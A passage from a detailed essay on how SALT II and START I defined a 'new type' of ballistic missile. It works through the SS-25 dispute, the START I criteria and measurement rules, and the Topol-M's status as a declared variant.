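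A gap of 50 percent leaves far more room for error than a gap of six or seven percent. Suppose the American estimates are 100 units for the SS-13 and 150 for the SS-25. If Akhromeyev was right, the first figure was too low and the second too high. The table shows how much of the gap remains if both estimates were wrong by the same percentage in Moscow's favour.

| Error in each estimate | True SS-13 | True SS-25 | Remaining difference |
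|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| 10% | 110 | 135 | 23% |
| 15% | 115 | 127.5 | 11% |
| 18% | 118 | 123 | 4% |
| 20% | 120 | 120 | 0% |

For the SS-25 to count as a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, its true throw-weight would have to be nearly 18 percent below the estimate and the SS-13's nearly 18 percent above. If the American figure for the SS-25 was exactly right, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have to be at least 43 percent above the estimate. Ordinary instrument error is unlikely to produce either result.

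A mistake about the SS-13's payload could more easily account for an error of 43 percent. Most of the missile's early tests were relatively short flights within the Soviet Union. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2*, a profile of the SS-13 under its Soviet name, 21 of the 25 launches from Plesetsk between 1966 and 1968 ended on the Kamchatka peninsula, and only four went the full distance into the Pacific. The profile gives a Western estimate of 1,200 pounds (about 545 kg) for the reentry vehicle, but lists payloads of 600 to 1,400 kg for the improved version that entered service in 1972. If the Soviet Union had flown an SS-13 with a payload of around a tonne and American analysts had missed it, an error of that size would be quite possible.

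The extra SS-25 flights in 1984 and 1985 could not remove this doubt, because they gave analysts a better figure only for the new missile, and the comparison also depended on the old one. The administration went from "probable" to "unquestionable" largely because of data about one of the two missiles, which is a reason to be wary of its growing confidence.

The definition of throw-weight also complicated the comparison, because it included the bus, and the SS-25 had one while the SS-13 did not. If designers put an unchanged 600 kg reentry vehicle on a new 300 kg bus, throw-weight rises by 50 percent although the warhead is no heavier. Throw-weight also rises if guidance equipment that was in the last stage of one missile is on the bus of the next. Akhromeyev's technicalities may have included an argument like this. It would explain some of the gap, but it would not have helped him much legally,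 because the definition counts a bus whether or not the comparison seems fair.

### The 50 percent rule

The charge about the reentry vehicle came from a separate provision, but it is easy to confuse with the claim about throw-weight because both involve a figure of 50 percent. An agreed statement to Article IV(10) of SALT II set minimum weights for reentry vehicles on ICBMs of types that had flown by 1 May 1979. If such a missile carried a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight.

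The drafters wanted to stop a government from deploying a single-warhead missile with room for more. If a reentry vehicle takes up more than half of the throw-weight, a second one of the same weight cannot fit. At exactly half, two would fit but leave no weight for the bus. At 30 percent, a missile could carry two and still have 40 percent left for the bus and decoys. The 50 percent figure also matched common practice. According to the Federation, the reentry vehicles and their warheads made up about half of the throw-weight on most ICBMs of both sides.

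The 50 percent rule applied only to old types, so it did not bind a new missile. But the Soviet Union had used its one exemption for a new type on the SS-24, so it could defend the SS-25 only by calling it an old type, which made the rule apply. American estimates put the reentry vehicle at between 40 and 50 percent of the SS-25's throw-weight, below the rule's minimum. If they were correct, the missile was illegal whether it was new or old.

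Soviet officials replied that the real reentry vehicle weighed more than half of the missile's throw-weight, and implied that the test flights had carried a lighter package of instruments instead. This is plausible, since engineers often care more about getting measurements from a test than about using a realistic warhead. American analysts had seen too few flights by early 1984 to disprove it. But it did not fully answer the charge, because the treaty's minimum applied to flight tests as well as deployment.

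The explanation also strengthened the other accusation. Suppose an SS-13 has a throw-weight of 600 kg and American analysts observe 900 kg for an SS-25, which is 50 percent more. If the object in place of the reentry vehicle makes up 45 percent of the 900 kg, it weighs 405 kg and everything else weighs 495 kg. The real reentry vehicle must then weigh at least 495 kg to make up half the total, so the deployed missile's throw-weight would be at least 990 kg, or 65 percent more than the SS-13's. Moscow could rebut this only if the American figures for the SS-13 were badly wrong, so both of its defences depended on the same old data.

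The same estimates suggest that the SS-25 flew with a warhead no heavier than the SS-13's, although Gertz described the secret report's finding as 50 percent more "warhead weight". If the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater, and the reentry vehicle made up 40 to 50 percent of it but nearly all of the SS-13's, then the SS-25's reentry vehicle was 25 to 40 percent lighter. Most of the added weight would then have been in the bus.

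American officials considered two other legal arguments that the Soviet Union might use. One was that the SS-25 fell under a more lenient rule for single-warhead missiles without an aiming device, because the SS-13 had none. That rule only required the reentry vehicle to weigh at least as much as the lightest one on any of the country's MIRVed ICBMs. But the rule is most naturally read as requiring that the missile being tested lack the device, and the SS-25 had one. The Soviet Union did not pursue this argument.

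The other argument was that the SS-25 might count as a version of the SS-24, whose dimensions could still change during testing. This might have excused some early tests, but it could not have excused deploying both missiles, because the five percent limit applied by the time of deployment and the SS-24 was far larger and carried ten warheads. Moscow had also ruled out this argument by insisting that the SS-25 was a version of the SS-13.

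The Federation thought it improbable that the SS-25 could carry even one extra warhead if its reentry vehicle made up 40 to 50 percent of the throw-weight. That holds for warheads of the same weight, but a country can also build smaller ones. According to the Federation's profile of the missile, the Soviet Union later flew the SS-25 at least once with four MIRVs and may have flown it with two in 1991. The concern behind the rule was reasonable, even though the Soviet Union never developed these versions further and the breach, if there was one, did not lead to a force of SS-25s with several warheads.

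### What encryption hid

A missile under test typically sent its telemetry over 40 to 60 channels, each carrying a different measurement. Soviet engineers had encrypted some channels since the mid-1970s and reportedly encrypted far more from about 1981. American officials told the Washington Post that the SS-25's telemetry was the most heavily encrypted.

Acceleration is especially useful for checking the 50 percent rule. If a bus pushes with constant force and releases a reentry vehicle that makes up exactly half of the throw-weight, the remaining half accelerates twice as fast. If the reentry vehicle makes up only 40 percent, the acceleration rises by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. An analyst who could read the acceleration channel would not need to know the engine's thrust. The real calculation has to allow for decoys and for fuel burned between measurements, but readable telemetry would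 have greatly narrowed the dispute over the reentry vehicle. It could not have shown whether the object released was a real reentry vehicle or a lighter substitute.

Other sources of information were also poor. American surveillance ships in the Bering Sea, near the impact area, were reportedly out of action for at least one SS-25 test. The missile travelled in a closed canister, and according to the secret report of December 1985, American observers had never seen the canister and its launcher uncovered at the test site. Soviet officials had said in 1984 that their forces were under strict orders not to conceal missiles. Even a clear photograph of a canister would have given only an upper limit on the size of the missile inside. The Federation lists the canister as 2.0 m wide and the missile as 1.80 m, a difference of ten percent, twice the treaty's tolerance.

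American negotiators had admitted that deciding when encryption impeded verification, and so broke the treaty, was a "judgment call". The subject was so sensitive that for several years they were forbidden to say the word "telemetry" to their Soviet counterparts, and a Soviet negotiator finally raised it. According to Miller, the rule was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because the United States would have disclosed what its listening stations could do if it had listed precisely which channels it needed.

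American officials said that encryption prevented them from verifying compliance, but they also said they knew the SS-25 had 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13. These claims were in some tension, though they could both be true, since a government may lack the data to measure a five percent change and still recognise a very large one. But the heavier the encryption, the less reason there was to trust an exact figure, and the administration did not publish the calculation behind the 50 percent figure.

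The Soviet Union could at least reduce encryption in its next test. The Standing Consultative Commission had settled a comparable problem in the 1970s, when American analysts saw what looked like forbidden new missile silos and Soviet officials supplied information showing that they were not for missiles. According to Miller, Moscow now refused to discuss SALT II questions in the Commission because the United States would not ratify the treaty. Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation at the end of the SALT II talks, thought that the American refusal to ratify had also caused the increase in encryption. He called this his "subjective view", but it is consistent with the timing.

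### Running the five percent test on later figures

Figures that became available after the dispute allow the test to be applied to all six criteria. The table compares the SS-25 with the RT-2P, the improved SS-13 that entered service in 1972, using the Federation of American Scientists profiles of the two missiles. The profiles combine Russian and Western sources, and some of their figures conflict, so the table gives ranges.

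| Criterion | SS-13 (RT-2P) | SS-25 | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | 3 | 3 | None | Existing type |
| Propellant | Solid | Solid | None | Existing type |
| Length | 21.27 m | 20.5–21.5 m | −3.6% to +1.1% | Existing type |
| Largest diameter | 1.84–1.95 m | 1.80–1.86 m | −7.7% to +1.1% | Unclear |
| Launch-weight | 51.6–51.9 t | 45.1 t | −12.6% to −13.1% | New type |
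| Throw-weight | 600–1,400 kg | 1,000–1,200 kg | −29% to +100% | Probably new type |

Length supports the Soviet claim, at least if it includes the front section with the warhead. Without that section, the SS-25 is 18.5 m long and the SS-13 about 19.7 m, a difference of about six percent. The comparison of diameters depends on whether one uses the figures for the whole missile or for the body of the first stage. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol*, part of START I, gives inspectors a diameter of 1.80 m for the SS-25. This supports the smaller figure for that missile but does not show which figure is right for the SS-13.

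Throw-weight looks worse for Moscow, though the figures for the SS-13 vary too widely to be conclusive. If the SS-25's throw-weight was 1,000 kg, it would pass only if the SS-13's was between about 952 and 1,053 kg. That is conceivable, because the Federation's profile lists a payload of up to a tonne for a later version of the SS-13. But Moscow could not simply use the highest available figure, 1,400 kg. With a nose cone of that weight, the SS-13 reached only 4,000 to 5,000 km, less than the minimum range for an ICBM, and the SS-25's throw-weight would be 29 percent too small by comparison.

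The Soviet claim fails most clearly on launch-weight. The SS-25 weighed 45.1 tonnes, over six tonnes less than the RT-2P, whereas the treaty allowed a difference of about 2.6 tonnes. *RT-2PM Topol (SS-25)*, a page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the same weight for the SS-25, but it may share a source with the page used for the figure above.

Moscow might have preferred to compare the SS-25 with the original SS-13 of 1968, for which the Federation lists a launch-weight as low as 46.1 tonnes, a difference of only two percent. But that figure must be wrong or measure something else, because the same table gives the three fuelled stages of that version a combined weight of 47.65 tonnes without the payload. The 545 kg payload brings the total to about 48.2 tonnes, which makes the SS-25 more than six percent lighter. SALT II's exception for missiles with lighter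 loads did not help Moscow either, because the SS-25 had redesigned stages made of composite materials.

One measurement outside the tolerance was enough, so on these figures the SS-25 was a second new type, and the United States was right about the violation. The public argument had focused on the SS-25 being too powerful, but the clearest evidence of a violation is that it was too light. According to the Federation's later profile, American officials considered it "clearly more than 5% larger" than the SS-13, with twice the throw-weight. By the profile's own figures, however, it was lighter and no more than about one percent longer.

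Soviet negotiators had foreseen this possibility in the late 1970s. After the two sides had agreed on a five percent limit on changes, the Soviet delegation suddenly proposed that it apply only to increases. American analysts suspected that the Soviets wanted to be free to build new, smaller missiles, including one with a single warhead. If the United States had accepted the proposal, the SS-25's lower weight and possibly smaller diameter would have been irrelevant, and the case against the missile would have depended only on throw-weight, for which the evidence was weakest.

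The missile's history also contradicts the official Soviet account. The Soviet government ordered its development on 19 July 1977, before the negotiators had agreed on the five percent limit, so the designers could not have started with that limit in mind. The Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology developed the missile under Alexander Nadiradze. Both the Federation of American Scientists and CSIS trace the design to two mobile missiles, the SS-16 and the SS-20, and the Federation describes it as a replacement for the widely deployed SS-11. The SS-25 had some connection with the SS-13, because Nadiradze had taken over that programme in 1973 and SS-25s eventually replaced some of the old missiles. But the Soviet Union had deployed 288 SS-25s by 1991, nearly five times the number of SS-13s it had ever fielded.

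Under Article IV(9), a missile's legality depended on whether its measurements matched the SS-13's, not on whether it was developed from the SS-13 or the SS-16. Moscow could hardly use the SS-16 as the baseline after promising in SALT II to give it up, so the SS-13 was the obvious candidate. The SS-13's Soviet designation, RT-2, also reappears in the SS-25's, RT-2PM.

### A different kind of evidence

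The SS-25 caused another dispute during the negotiations for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the two countries gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. American negotiators worried that the Soviet Union could hide an SS-20, which carried three warheads, in the canister of a single-warhead SS-25, and that satellite images would not show the difference.

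After considerable discussion, the Soviet Union let American inspectors stand beside the closed canister with a radiation detector. Nuclear warheads emit fast neutrons, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The two governments agreed on the detailed procedures in December 1989. Inspectors could then tell whether a canister held one warhead or three without opening it, decrypting a signal or relying on an estimate from the 1960s.

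## 1991: how START I redefined a new type

SALT II allowed only one new type of missile, so a government had an incentive to describe a changed missile as an old one. START I reversed this incentive. It permitted new types of every missile except heavy ones, but it fixed the number of warheads counted for each existing type, so a government that wanted a different number had to show that its missile was new. The negotiators therefore had to guard against exaggerated claims of change rather than denials of it, and they deliberately made the new definition hard to satisfy.

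START I consists of a main text and nine associated documents, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, and the rules on new types are spread across several of them. American officials wrote this long analysis, which often gives the reason for a rule, though only as the United States saw it.

### What a government gained from a new type

START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of the warheads on ballistic missiles (State Department, *START Treaty*, treaty articles). Both sides counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. For example, the Trident D-5, an American submarine missile, counted as eight warheads even when it carried fewer (Arms Control Association).

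A side could never raise the number of warheads counted for each missile of an existing type. It could lower that number for a few types, by up to 1,250 warheads in all. A new type got its own count, based on the most reentry vehicles any missile of that type had carried in flight.

Suppose a country has 100 missiles that count as eight warheads each but carry only four. They use up 800 of the 4,900 warheads it is allowed. If a small modification made them a new type with four warheads, they would use up 400, and the country could put the other 400 on different missiles. A new type could also allow more warheads on each missile. A missile that counted as one warhead could not legally carry three, but a new type that had flown with three could.

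According to the analysis that the Federation of American Scientists publishes, American officials wanted a side to make a "significant effort, including engineering development and flight-testing", before it got these benefits. They also had a practical reason. If one missile counted as eight warheads and a nearly identical one as four, inspectors would struggle to tell which number applied to the missile they were inspecting.

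The treaty also limited the number of warheads counted for a new type. Once a side had lowered this number for any ICBM other than the American Minuteman III, none of its new ICBM types could have a number above the lowest reduced one. If the Soviet Union cut a six-warhead missile to three, for example, it could not then introduce a new ICBM with four. A new type's number could be lowered later but not raised, since the ban on increases applied to new and existing types alike.

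START I banned new types of heavy ICBMs, so the owner of the SS-18 still had an incentive to call a modified version an existing type. A definition of "new type" that is hard to meet weakens such a ban, because the owner can change a missile a good deal before it counts as new. So the negotiators also forbade any increase in the launch-weight or throw-weight of an existing heavy ICBM.

### The criteria

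A missile was a new type if it differed from every previously declared type in at least one of the ways listed in the State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. The table lists these alongside the SALT II test.

| Characteristic | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference |
| Propellant of any stage, liquid or solid | Any difference | Any difference |
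| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length of the missile | More than 5% | 10% or more, without the front section |
| Length of the first stage | No test | 10% or more |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, first stage only |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | Increase of 21% or more, with a change of 5% or more in first-stage length |

START I doubled the tolerance for changes in launch weight. A missile seven percent heavier at launch than its predecessor would have been a new type under SALT II, but under START I it was the same type if nothing else had changed. The wider tolerance made it harder for an owner to have a missile counted as new, even though it looks like a relaxation.

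The five percent threshold for diameter is lower than the ten percent threshold for length, but the two correspond to a similar amount of extra propellant. Widening a first stage by five percent without lengthening it adds about ten percent to its volume, as does lengthening it by ten percent. The treaty gives no reason for the five percent figure.

Adding one stage was enough to make a different missile. An American research booster called STARS used the first two stages of an old submarine missile, the Polaris A-3, with a third motor on top. The two governments recorded in an agreed statement that STARS was not a Polaris A-3. Relabelling a missile's bus as a stage would not have had the same result, because the treaty's definition of a stage excluded buses.

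Under SALT II, a change in throw-weight alone could make a missile a new type. Under START I, that rule would have let an owner obtain a new warhead count for an unchanged missile, by flying it with a heavier load over a shorter distance to demonstrate a higher throw-weight. START I also required a change in the length of the first stage, the missile's largest component, which inspectors could measure. If the first stage was eight metres long, the owner had to lengthen or shorten it by at least 40 cm.

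Only an increase in throw-weight counted, although a decrease in any other measurement could make a missile new. This is probably because throw-weight is very easy to reduce. The owner only has to remove a reentry vehicle, a change SALT II had specifically exempted, or fit a lighter one. If START I had counted decreases in throw-weight, an owner could have taken weight off an old missile and used the change to support a claim for a lower warhead number.

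The 21 percent threshold also matched a separate limit, which barred a side from raising the throw-weight of an existing type by more than 21 percent of its initial value. A larger increase could have made room for extra warheads while the official count stayed the same. Suppose an old missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kg and a first stage eight metres long, and no other characteristic changes enough to matter.

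| New throw-weight | New first-stage length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150 kg (+15%) | 8.5 m (+6.3%) | Existing type |
| 1,300 kg (+30%) | 8.5 m (+6.3%) | New type |
| 1,300 kg (+30%) | 8.2 m (+2.5%) | Existing type, over the permitted limit |
| 700 kg (−30%) | 8.5 m (+6.3%) | Existing type |

In the third case the owner has broken the treaty, because the missile has too much throw-weight to count as an old type but has not changed enough to count as a new one.

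### Different from every earlier missile

A new missile had to differ from every earlier type, but how it differed could vary from one earlier type to another. In the invented example below, all four missiles have similar throw-weights and first-stage lengths.

| | New missile | Old type A | Old type B | Old type C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Propellant | Solid | Solid | Liquid | Solid |
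| Launch-weight | 47 t | 46 t | 49 t | 45 t |
| Length without front section | 18.0 m | 17.5 m | 18.8 m | 18.5 m |
| First-stage diameter | 1.90 m | 1.86 m | 1.95 m | 1.80 m |
| Decisive difference | | Number of stages | Propellant | Diameter (+5.6%) |

The claim succeeds, even though the new missile's weight and length are within five percent of all three old ones. If the owner had also declared a fourth missile with three solid stages, a first-stage diameter of 1.85 m and otherwise similar measurements, the claim would fail, because the new missile would be only 2.7 percent wider than the fourth.

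SALT II had used much the same comparison, but a long list of old missiles helped an owner under that treaty, because a missile needed to match only one of them, as Moscow tried to do with the SS-13. Under START I, a long list made it harder for a missile to count as a new type, because it had to differ from every old one. The treaty named seven existing types of Soviet ICBM and listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 separately. Moscow had in effect given up its claim that one was a version of the other, though by then the claim no longer had any value.

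Retiring a missile did not remove it from the list. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the data exchange kept the dimensions of retired types as a baseline for judging new ones. But the list omitted a few missiles from before the treaty, including the Soviet SS-9 and the American Titan II. Both had left service, and the two countries planned to use them only to launch satellites. If either country had flown one with a reentry vehicle again, the missile would have counted as a new type, despite dating from the 1960s.

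### Variants and missiles that changed homes

SALT II classed missiles as old or new and did not record smaller changes. START I added a class between the two, the variant. The owner had to declare a missile a variant if any of its dimensions differed by more than three percent from those of another missile of its type, but not by enough to make it new. Declaring a variant was optional for smaller differences.

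If a missile's first stage is 1.80 m in diameter, widening it to 1.83 m is a 1.7 percent change, which the owner may declare as a variant or leave unrecorded. Widening it to 1.86 m is a 3.3 percent change, and the owner must declare a variant. At 1.89 m the change reaches five percent, and the missile is a new type if it also differs sufficiently from every other declared type.

A variant kept the warhead number of its type, so declaring one brought no advantage in counting. The owner also had to supply separate technical data and exhibit the missile to the other side's inspectors. The other side therefore learned about moderate changes as they happened, before they added up to a disputed new type.

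The definition's wording left open whether a later version of a missile must be compared with declared variants as well as with the original. Suppose the original missile is 1.80 m wide and a declared variant is 1.88 m. A later version at 1.92 m is 6.7 percent wider than the original but only 2.1 percent wider than the variant. The definition requires a difference from each earlier "type" and does not mention variants. Comparing the later version with both would better suit the negotiators' aim of making new-type status take real effort, but the text does not require it.

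Another possible loophole involved moving a missile between land and sea. The criteria applied separately to ICBMs and SLBMs, so a new ICBM only had to differ from earlier ICBMs. A country might have put a submarine missile in a silo and claimed it was a new type because no earlier ICBM resembled it.

American officials argued that the treaty's definitions already prevented this. An SLBM was a missile of any type that had been on a submarine, and once a side had based one missile of a type in a silo, every missile of that type would count as land-based as well. The type would then be both an ICBM and an SLBM, and the rules for both classes would apply. It would keep its old warhead number and throw-weight limit. A Trident D-5 in a silo would still have counted as eight warheads. The treaty separately banned putting an SLBM on a mobile land launcher.

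### Measuring the missile

Unlike SALT II, START I required both governments to declare the dimensions of their missiles in a shared database and to report any changes. Under the State Department's *Other Requirements*, an annex to the database agreement, they gave dimensions under two metres to the nearest centimetre and larger ones to the nearest ten centimetres. They also supplied photographs of each missile beside a gauge marked in half-metres.

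The coarser rounding could matter for wide missiles. For a first stage 2.4 m wide, a 5 percent increase would bring the width to 2.52 m. A stage 2.53 m wide would exceed that threshold but be declared as 2.5 m, an apparent increase of only 4.2 percent. Rounded data were good enough to identify a missile, but a claim near the threshold needed a direct measurement.

The annex has two definitions of first-stage length. For ordinary purposes, such as recognising a missile during an inspection, the length runs from the edge of the engine nozzle to the point where the stage separates in flight or, for missiles stored in pieces, to where it joins the rest of the missile. For a new-type claim based on first-stage length, it covers only the part that holds the propellant. In a solid-fuel stage, this is the motor case, measured from where its rear dome meets the nozzle to the top of its front dome.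 In a liquid-fuel stage, it runs from the bottom of the lowest tank to the top of the highest.

Under the narrower definition, easy ways of lengthening a stage do not count. Suppose an 8 m stage consists of a 6.5 m motor case, a nozzle and a connecting ring. If the owner fits a longer nozzle and ring that add 80 cm, the whole stage is ten percent longer, but the claim to a new type fails because the motor case has not changed. The owner would have to lengthen the case by 65 cm, which means designing a new motor.

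The length of the whole missile included the nozzle but not the front section, so fitting a longer nose cone could not make a missile count as a new type. Lengthening the nozzle was unlikely to work either, because an 18-metre missile had to become 1.8 metres longer or shorter.

Each side then had to present a missile of each type and variant at a technical characteristics exhibition, where the other side's inspectors measured it and checked it against the declared data. For a new solid-fuel type, the State Department's *Procedures for Confirming the Dimensions of ICBMs and SLBMs* required the owner to display the first stage separately, with its propellant inside. The owner could normally choose whether the assembled missile was live, empty or inert. If the claim to a new type depended on the missile's length, however, the assembled missile had to contain propellant, presumably so that the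 owner could not satisfy the rule with a lengthened shell.

These exhibitions also covered existing missiles. The Soviet Union had to take an SS-25 out of its canister and display the first stage separately. It also had to exhibit the SS-13, though not as an assembled missile. Inspectors could measure only at places their hosts pointed out, but they no longer had to infer a missile's diameter from a photograph of its container.

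If one side claimed a new type because of a change in launch-weight, the treaty gave the other side the right to weigh both the old missile and the new one, or to establish their weights by another agreed method. The treaty did not set out a procedure for this. Before the new type entered service, the two governments had to agree on one in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, a body the treaty created to settle such questions.

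### Measuring throw-weight

Inspectors at an exhibition could not measure throw-weight, because it depends on what a missile can carry in flight. The two governments relied on national technical means to measure it, so they needed the telemetry that the Soviet Union had encrypted in the 1980s.

START I required each side to broadcast all measurements made on board during a test flight. It banned encryption, jamming, narrow beams that only a friendly station could receive, and recording the data in a capsule for later recovery. After each flight, the testing side had to give the other side tapes of the telemetry, along with data for interpreting them. Each side could still withhold some data on up to eleven flights a year, with no more than four of these for any one type that had flown with a bus. The testing side also chose which measurements to make.

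The State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* had to address two opposite incentives. An owner might overstate a missile's throw-weight so that it qualified as a new type. Once it qualified, the owner might prefer to understate its throw-weight, because each side's total throw-weight was limited to 3,600 tonnes and a higher throw-weight could also raise the warhead count.

A new type's official figure, its accountable throw-weight, was the greatest throw-weight it had demonstrated in tests. The protocol also set a minimum, so that an owner could not test a powerful missile with only light loads and declare a low figure. The accountable throw-weight could not be less than the missile's calculated maximum over 11,000 km for an ICBM or 9,500 km for an SLBM.

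Owners used their own methods for this calculation, but the protocol standardised the main assumptions. They had to treat the Earth as a non-rotating sphere, ignore air resistance on the reentry vehicle and assume full propellant tanks. They could assume that at most one percent of a solid stage's propellant, or two percent of a liquid stage's, remained unused.

START I also counted some ballast as throw-weight. Otherwise, a country could have tested a missile with a heavier payload and avoided having the extra weight counted by dropping it just before the last engine shut down. Throw-weight therefore included anything that separated from the last stage once that stage was within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed. Weight dropped earlier did not count, because the flight would not have tested the missile with a heavier load over a militarily useful distance.

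The Soviet side pointed out that a design can change during testing, and Soviet engineers often flew additional telemetry equipment on early tests over shorter distances. The protocol therefore did not count the first seven flights of a new type unless one of them exceeded the highest throw-weight from later tests before deployment by 20 percent or 250 kg, whichever was less.

If the best later test showed 1,000 kg, the margin was 20 percent of that, or 200 kg. An early flight with 1,150 kg would not affect the official figure, but one with 1,250 kg would. If the best later test showed 2,000 kg, 20 percent would be 400 kg, so the 250 kg limit applied instead. An owner might have used this margin to test a heavy load early and declare a lighter one, but the declared figure still could not be lower than the calculated maximum.

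Like SALT II, START I allowed for missiles still under development. A new type could remain a prototype, outside the main limits, for up to 20 test flights or until the owner deployed a launcher or declared the missile's values, whichever came first. The American Midgetman was at this stage when the two presidents signed the treaty. Before deployment, the owner also had to announce two test flights in advance, at least a month apart in practice, so that the other side could position its ships and aircraft.

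A separate document, the Thirty-fourth Agreed Statement, governed claims that relied on an increase in throw-weight. It required the owner to measure both the 21 percent increase and the five percent change in first-stage length against the same old missile. Suppose old type A has a throw-weight of 1,000 kg and an 8.0 m first stage, while old type B has 1,300 kg and 7.5 m. A missile with 1,300 kg and 8.0 m has 30 percent more throw-weight than A, but its first stage is the same length. Its first stage is 6.7 percent longer than B's, but its throw-weight is the same. The claim fails because the missile does not meet both requirements against either old type.

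The statement also set the distance for the demonstration. An ICBM had to show the higher throw-weight on a flight of at least 11,000 km, or at least 10,000 km if it could not fly that far. The 10,000 km minimum did not apply to a missile claimed to be new in comparison with the SS-25.

The SS-25 got its own rule because it had already carried its greatest demonstrated throw-weight more than 10,000 km. Suppose, with invented figures, that it had carried 1,000 kg over 10,500 km and could have carried 1,100 kg over 10,000 km. If the Soviet Union had tested a modified version over 10,000 km, the shorter distance alone would have added 100 kg. Engineers would then have needed only another ten percent to reach 1,210 kg, a 21 percent increase. American officials insisted on 11,000 km so that the whole 21 percent would have to come from improvements to the missile.

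### The 40 percent rule

START I kept SALT II's rule that a rehearsed release counted as a reentry vehicle. But an owner could still fly a powerful missile with one light reentry vehicle, declare it a single-warhead missile, and keep the unused capacity for a future crisis. START I therefore set a minimum warhead count that depended on the missile's throw-weight.

To find the minimum, the owner divided 40 percent of the accountable throw-weight by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, then took the nearest integer below the result. If the result was exactly four, the minimum was three. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kg, 40 percent is 480 kg.

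| Lightest reentry vehicle | Most carried in a test | Calculation | Minimum | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kg | 1 | 480 ÷ 300 = 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 kg | 1 | 480 ÷ 200 = 2.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 120 kg | 3 | 480 ÷ 120 = 4.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 kg | 1 | 480 ÷ 100 = 4.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 kg | 6 | 480 ÷ 100 = 4.8 | 4 | 6 |

A missile could therefore count as one warhead only if its lightest reentry vehicle weighed at least a fifth of the missile's throw-weight, or 240 kg in this example. The rule also discouraged owners from claiming a new type by increasing throw-weight, because the increase could raise the minimum warhead count. With a 90 kg reentry vehicle, raising the throw-weight from 1,000 to 1,250 kg raises the minimum from four warheads to five.

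SALT II had addressed the same problem with its 50 percent rule, which banned some missiles with a light single reentry vehicle. START I permitted such missiles but counted their spare capacity against the owner's total. This was a better remedy because the owner could keep the light reentry vehicle and accept a higher count, instead of having to abandon the design or deny the facts about it.

The rule assumed that a missile released its warheads in a familiar way. For a new type carrying several reentry vehicles in a "front section of a fundamentally new design", the two governments would decide in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission whether to apply the rule. Until they agreed, only the number of reentry vehicles flown in tests counted. This could have become a large loophole, so each side could have no more than two such types while the treaty lasted. The *Article-by-Article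 Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* notes that the negotiators defined such a design only by exclusion. They ruled out any missile that used a bus or its last stage to release its reentry vehicles one after another towards different targets.

### When the two sides disagreed

The country that owned a missile declared it a new type, and the other country checked the claim. If the other country was not satisfied, it could take the matter to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The two governments had to meet there whenever either asked but, as in the older Standing Consultative Commission, neither had to accept the other's view.

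The commission could also revise technical procedures without formally amending the treaty, as long as the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights. The governments regularly used the commission this way. The published treaty documents include changes made under numbered commission agreements, and the highest number cited in the main text is 45. One of these changes revised how inspectors confirmed the first-stage dimensions of submarine missiles.

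The negotiators left the commission some difficult questions about new types. It had to agree on the weighing procedure, how to treat unfamiliar front sections, and how to set a throw-weight if a country deployed a new missile before its eighth test flight, when there would be no later tests to use.

When the two governments disagreed about a missile's declared throw-weight, the owner's figure stood until they resolved the matter in the commission, and the dispute did not stop the owner from deploying the missile. According to the analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the other government could still accuse the owner of breaking the treaty. An owner willing to accept the accusation could keep the benefit of a doubtful figure for as long as the disagreement lasted.

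## 1994 to 2026: new-type claims under START I and New START

START I took effect on 5 December 1994. Fifteen days later, Russia first flew the Topol-M, an ICBM with three solid-fuel stages and a single warhead. American intelligence gave it its own designation, SS-27, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2UTTH*. Russia, however, had declared it a variant of the SS-25, so it was not a new type under the treaty. Moscow had earlier presented the SS-25 itself as a modernised SS-13.

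### The Topol-M as a variant

Russia made the declaration on 18 October 1993, more than a year before the first flight. On 4 November the two governments agreed that Russia would exhibit the missile to a team of up to 15 American inspectors. They recorded this in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 16*, which calls the missile the "RS-12M, Variant 2" (RS-12M was the treaty name for the SS-25). In October 1994 the commission's *Agreement Number 22* added the Topol-M's dimensions to the list that inspectors used to recognise missiles. The Topol-M's first stage was 6.9 m long and 1.86 m wide, compared with 7.4 m and 1.80 m for the SS-25.

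The treaty's data exchange makes the full test possible. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2007), a site run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, reproduces the dimensions and launch-weights that Russia declared and gives a throw-weight of 1,200 kg for the Topol-M. Podvig calculates that a 21 percent increase would bring the SS-25's throw-weight to 1,210 kg, which implies a starting value of 1,000 kg.

| Characteristic | SS-25 | Topol-M | Change | Change needed for a new type |
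|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | 3 | 3 | None | Any |
| Propellant | Solid | Solid | None | Any |
| Launch-weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +4.7% | 10% |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% | 10% |
| First-stage length, as measured for new-type claims | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% | 10%, or 5% with the throw-weight increase |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | 5% |
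| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% | Increase of 21% |

The Topol-M was therefore a variant, but its first stage had changed by more than five percent, so another 10 kg of throw-weight would have made it a new type. Under SALT II it would have been a new type, because its throw-weight had changed by far more than the five percent that treaty allowed.

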